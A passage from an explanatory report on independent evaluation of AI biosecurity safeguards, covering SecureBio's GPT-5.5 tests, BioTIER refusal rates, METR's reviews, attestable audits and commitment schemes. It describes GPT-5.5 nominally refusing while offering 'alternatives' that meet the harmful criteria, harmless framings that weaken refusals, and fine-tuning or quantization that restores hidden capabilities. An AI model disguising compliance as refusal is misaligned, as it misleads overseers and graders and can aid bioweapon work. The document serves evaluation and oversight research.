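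SecureBio went further than the other reviewers by testing a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had already fine-tuned. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found that this version generally did better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1 but was less reliable than o3. SecureBio could have caught a serious mistake in OpenAI's biology scores, but it could not have measured how much capability a better fine-tuning attack would have recovered, because OpenAI had done all the fine-tuning.

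### SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5

Lending an unreleased model to named testers is now common for closed models too. SecureBio had access to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, before its release, with the company's biology filters switched off. SecureBio used its own tests and graded them itself. The later version scored:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% |
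| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% |
| World-Class Biology | 53.2% |

On each test it outscored every human expert, apart from one who had answered only two of the World-Class Biology questions.

SecureBio also had the model carry out tasks with biological software. In one planning task, the model said in every run that it would not help, but it often went on to offer an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. A grader that looked only for refusals would have recorded a perfect safety score. SecureBio noticed the problem because its staff could read the full responses and had a rubric for grading their content.

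Three specialists with doctorates then spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions. They found that a harmless framing sometimes weakened a refusal. SecureBio did not test jailbreaks systematically, and it says it is uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards. Its testers could write their own prompts, but their results provide little evidence about the strongest attacks.

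### BioTIER

Outsiders can test how a released model responds to ordinary requests without the developer's cooperation. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports such a test of 52 models from 10 major developers. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts, made up of 398 requests for information that a model should not give the general public and 144 questions about harmless biology.

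The most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous prompts, and the least cautious refused under 10 per cent. No open-weight model refused even half. Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and the lowest score on these was 75 per cent.

Because SecureBio chose the models and the prompts, no developer could leave out an unfavourable result. But SecureBio has yet to test resistance to jailbreaks, and BioTIER does not include fine-tuning, so the scores measure only how safeguards perform when nobody is trying to break them. SecureBio gives the prompts to developers and verified researchers on request, so others can repeat the test, but a developer could also train a model to refuse these particular prompts.

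The results for closed models also went out of date quickly. Within three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30 per cent after Google added a filter, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less often. Someone who repeats a test on a closed model may therefore get a different score even if both tests were run correctly. Downloaded weights stay the same, so open-weight models are easier to check.

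### What testers may publish

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of an internal report by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers relied solely on that report, without the wider access Anthropic later announced for evaluators, and call their review relatively lightweight.

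METR and Anthropic worked under different terms in a longer study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Those terms would suit a test of a defense, although this study was not one. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

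Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the results. In return, METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

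Readers can't use such statements to check the hidden evidence, but the statements show how much of a conclusion readers have to take on trust. OpenAI's published contract excerpts are more restrictive. Testers must submit any publication for approval and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI never released its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, so a tester bound by a clause like this would still need permission to publish those models' answers.

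### Secure hardware

Some technical methods reduce the need for trust between the developer and the tester. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so that even the computer's owner cannot read or change what runs inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to run a private test on a private model:

1. The tester and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
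2. The developer loads the encrypted model into the sealed environment, and the tester loads the encrypted code and questions.
3. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall score.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the code and the questions. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does.

The tester never gets the weights, and the developer never sees the questions. Anyone can later compare hashes to check that a model is the one that got the score.

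The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to 4 bits on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for a full-precision version on a graphics processor. By the researchers' price figures, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. They expect hardware with secure graphics processors to reduce that multiple to as little as five. Commercial services already run language models in such secure environments, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) concludes that this is becoming practical.

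For some safeguards, a compressed model's score may not apply to the original. Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed that storing each weight in 4 bits can bring back knowledge that unlearning had hidden. Everyone involved must also trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack several such systems.

Even with perfect hardware, the signed statement proves only that a certain model got a certain score on a certain test. The test may still use a weak attack or a faulty rubric. Releasing just one number makes a grading mistake harder to find, because nobody can read the responses. SecureBio would probably not have noticed GPT-5.5's half-refusals from a single score.

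Schnabl and colleagues note that their protocol could include fine-tuning before the test. An outsider could then attack a private model with private data without either side seeing what the other supplied. This extension would address the problem of weak attacks, but they haven't built it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers used in it. It relies on mathematics rather than trust in a hardware maker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype developed with outside researchers. A provider first publishes a commitment to a model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. For each response, the provider then produces a proof that the committed model generated it.

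The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one graphics processor. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Per processor, FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as long as running the model normally.

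That is too slow for most commercial services, but not for a test. Take one with 1,273 questions, as many as WMDP's biology part, and 1,024 tokens for each. Producing the proofs would take

1,273 × 1,024 / 110 ≈ 11,850 seconds

or about 3.3 hours, after a one-time preparation of 39 minutes. The proofs would fill about 24 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take about 6 hours.

The proofs would show which model gave the answers, but not that the score is right. A tester with the answer key can work out the score, but proving it to the public without revealing the questions would also require a proof of the grading. If a language model did the grading, that model would need proofs too. Anthropic also does not promise that its paper, its formally checked protocol and its program match exactly.

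FlashProve also does not prove anything about how a developer trained the model. If OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss badly, it could have committed to the resulting weights and produced valid proofs of low scores. Such proofs would add little for the released gpt-oss, since anyone can run that model and compare the answers.

### Fixing the test in advance

A much simpler method is ready to use now. Before the attack, the developer puts the questions, the rubric and the pass mark in a file D, adds a long random number r, and publishes

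h = H(D, r)

where H is a standard hash function. The published value reveals nothing useful about D. Later the developer gives D and r to an outsider, who calculates the hash again. If the result matches, the developer has not changed the test since publishing h. The random number prevents guessing: without it, anyone could find a secret pass mark by calculating the hash of every whole number from 0 to 100.

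OpenAI could have used this method to keep its internal thresholds secret and still prove to METR afterwards that it had set them before seeing the results. METR suggests a more open compromise, in which developers share specific thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that relies on them.

A commitment prevents a developer from changing the pass mark after the results are in, but it doesn't prove that the questions are good or that the people who built the defense had not seen them. A developer could still publish five commitments and open only the one that looks best, so outsiders need a public record of all of them. The commitment should not limit the attacks, because an adaptive attacker has to be able to respond to the finished defense.

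### Reporting standards

Companies can also make private results easier to judge by describing the tests better. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts. A report should state, for example:

- which results would indicate a dangerous ability and which would rule it out
- how the developer wrote and checked the grading criteria
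- which model did the grading, and whether anyone compared its marks with those of people or other models
- which safeguards were active, and how many times the developer ran the test
- what would have shown the conclusion to be wrong, and whether the developer had registered this in advance

If some details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to share those details with an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include that party's statement in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with such bodies, so this would often require little new disclosure.

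The standard would have drawn attention to several gaps in OpenAI's account of gpt-oss, including the missing criteria for high risk and the absence of any described check on the ProtocolQA grader. But it covers only how well a test is reported, so a developer could meet every applicable criterion and still have used a weak attack, though a reader would be more likely to notice.

### Bounties

A developer can let many more people design attacks by offering a bounty for breaking a safeguard, much as Nasr and colleagues paid prizes in their prompt-injection competition. If the model is open-weight, entrants can fine-tune their own copies without special permission.

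If the questions are private, somebody must run them on each entrant's modified model and decide who has won. The developer has an interest in the outcome, so an independent body would be a better judge. A successful entrant would also have a model with the dangerous ability restored. Developers could avoid this by testing the same safeguard on a harmless subject, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, although the results might not carry over to weapons.

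An unclaimed reward is weak evidence that a safeguard works, because the best attackers may not have tried. It means more if the organisers publish how many people took part, what they attempted and how much computing power they used.

### Dependence, expertise and dangerous data

Before release, the developer decides who gets access for testing and for how long. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to its employees'. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic could take away any powers it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

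Paying assessors creates a similar problem. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the result. That removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but assessors may still want to please it so that they are invited back.

These objections are serious, but outside testers have published results that developers would not have chosen. METR disclosed that OpenAI had not shared its thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody can tell how many critical findings testers softened or left out. It would help if testers had a right to publish with only dangerous or confidential details removed,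 and if governments or foundations funded their work.

The shortage of qualified testers is harder to fix. METR and SecureBio reviewed the gpt-oss study, and staff from both helped write STREAM. OpenAI, Meta and Reflection used SecureBio's biology tests, so a flaw common to those tests could affect all three companies' results in the same way. Testing tamper resistance also requires people who know both biology and model training, or two groups that work together.

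Every additional organisation that holds dangerous data could leak it. If each of five organisations had an independent 2 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 per cent. But outside testing does not always require copying the developer's data. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its own questions, and OpenAI offers not to keep the prompts of some testers. For tampering tests, outsiders could fine-tune the model on the developer's computers and leave the modified weights there. The developer would then see the attack, but neither side would have to hand over its most dangerous material.
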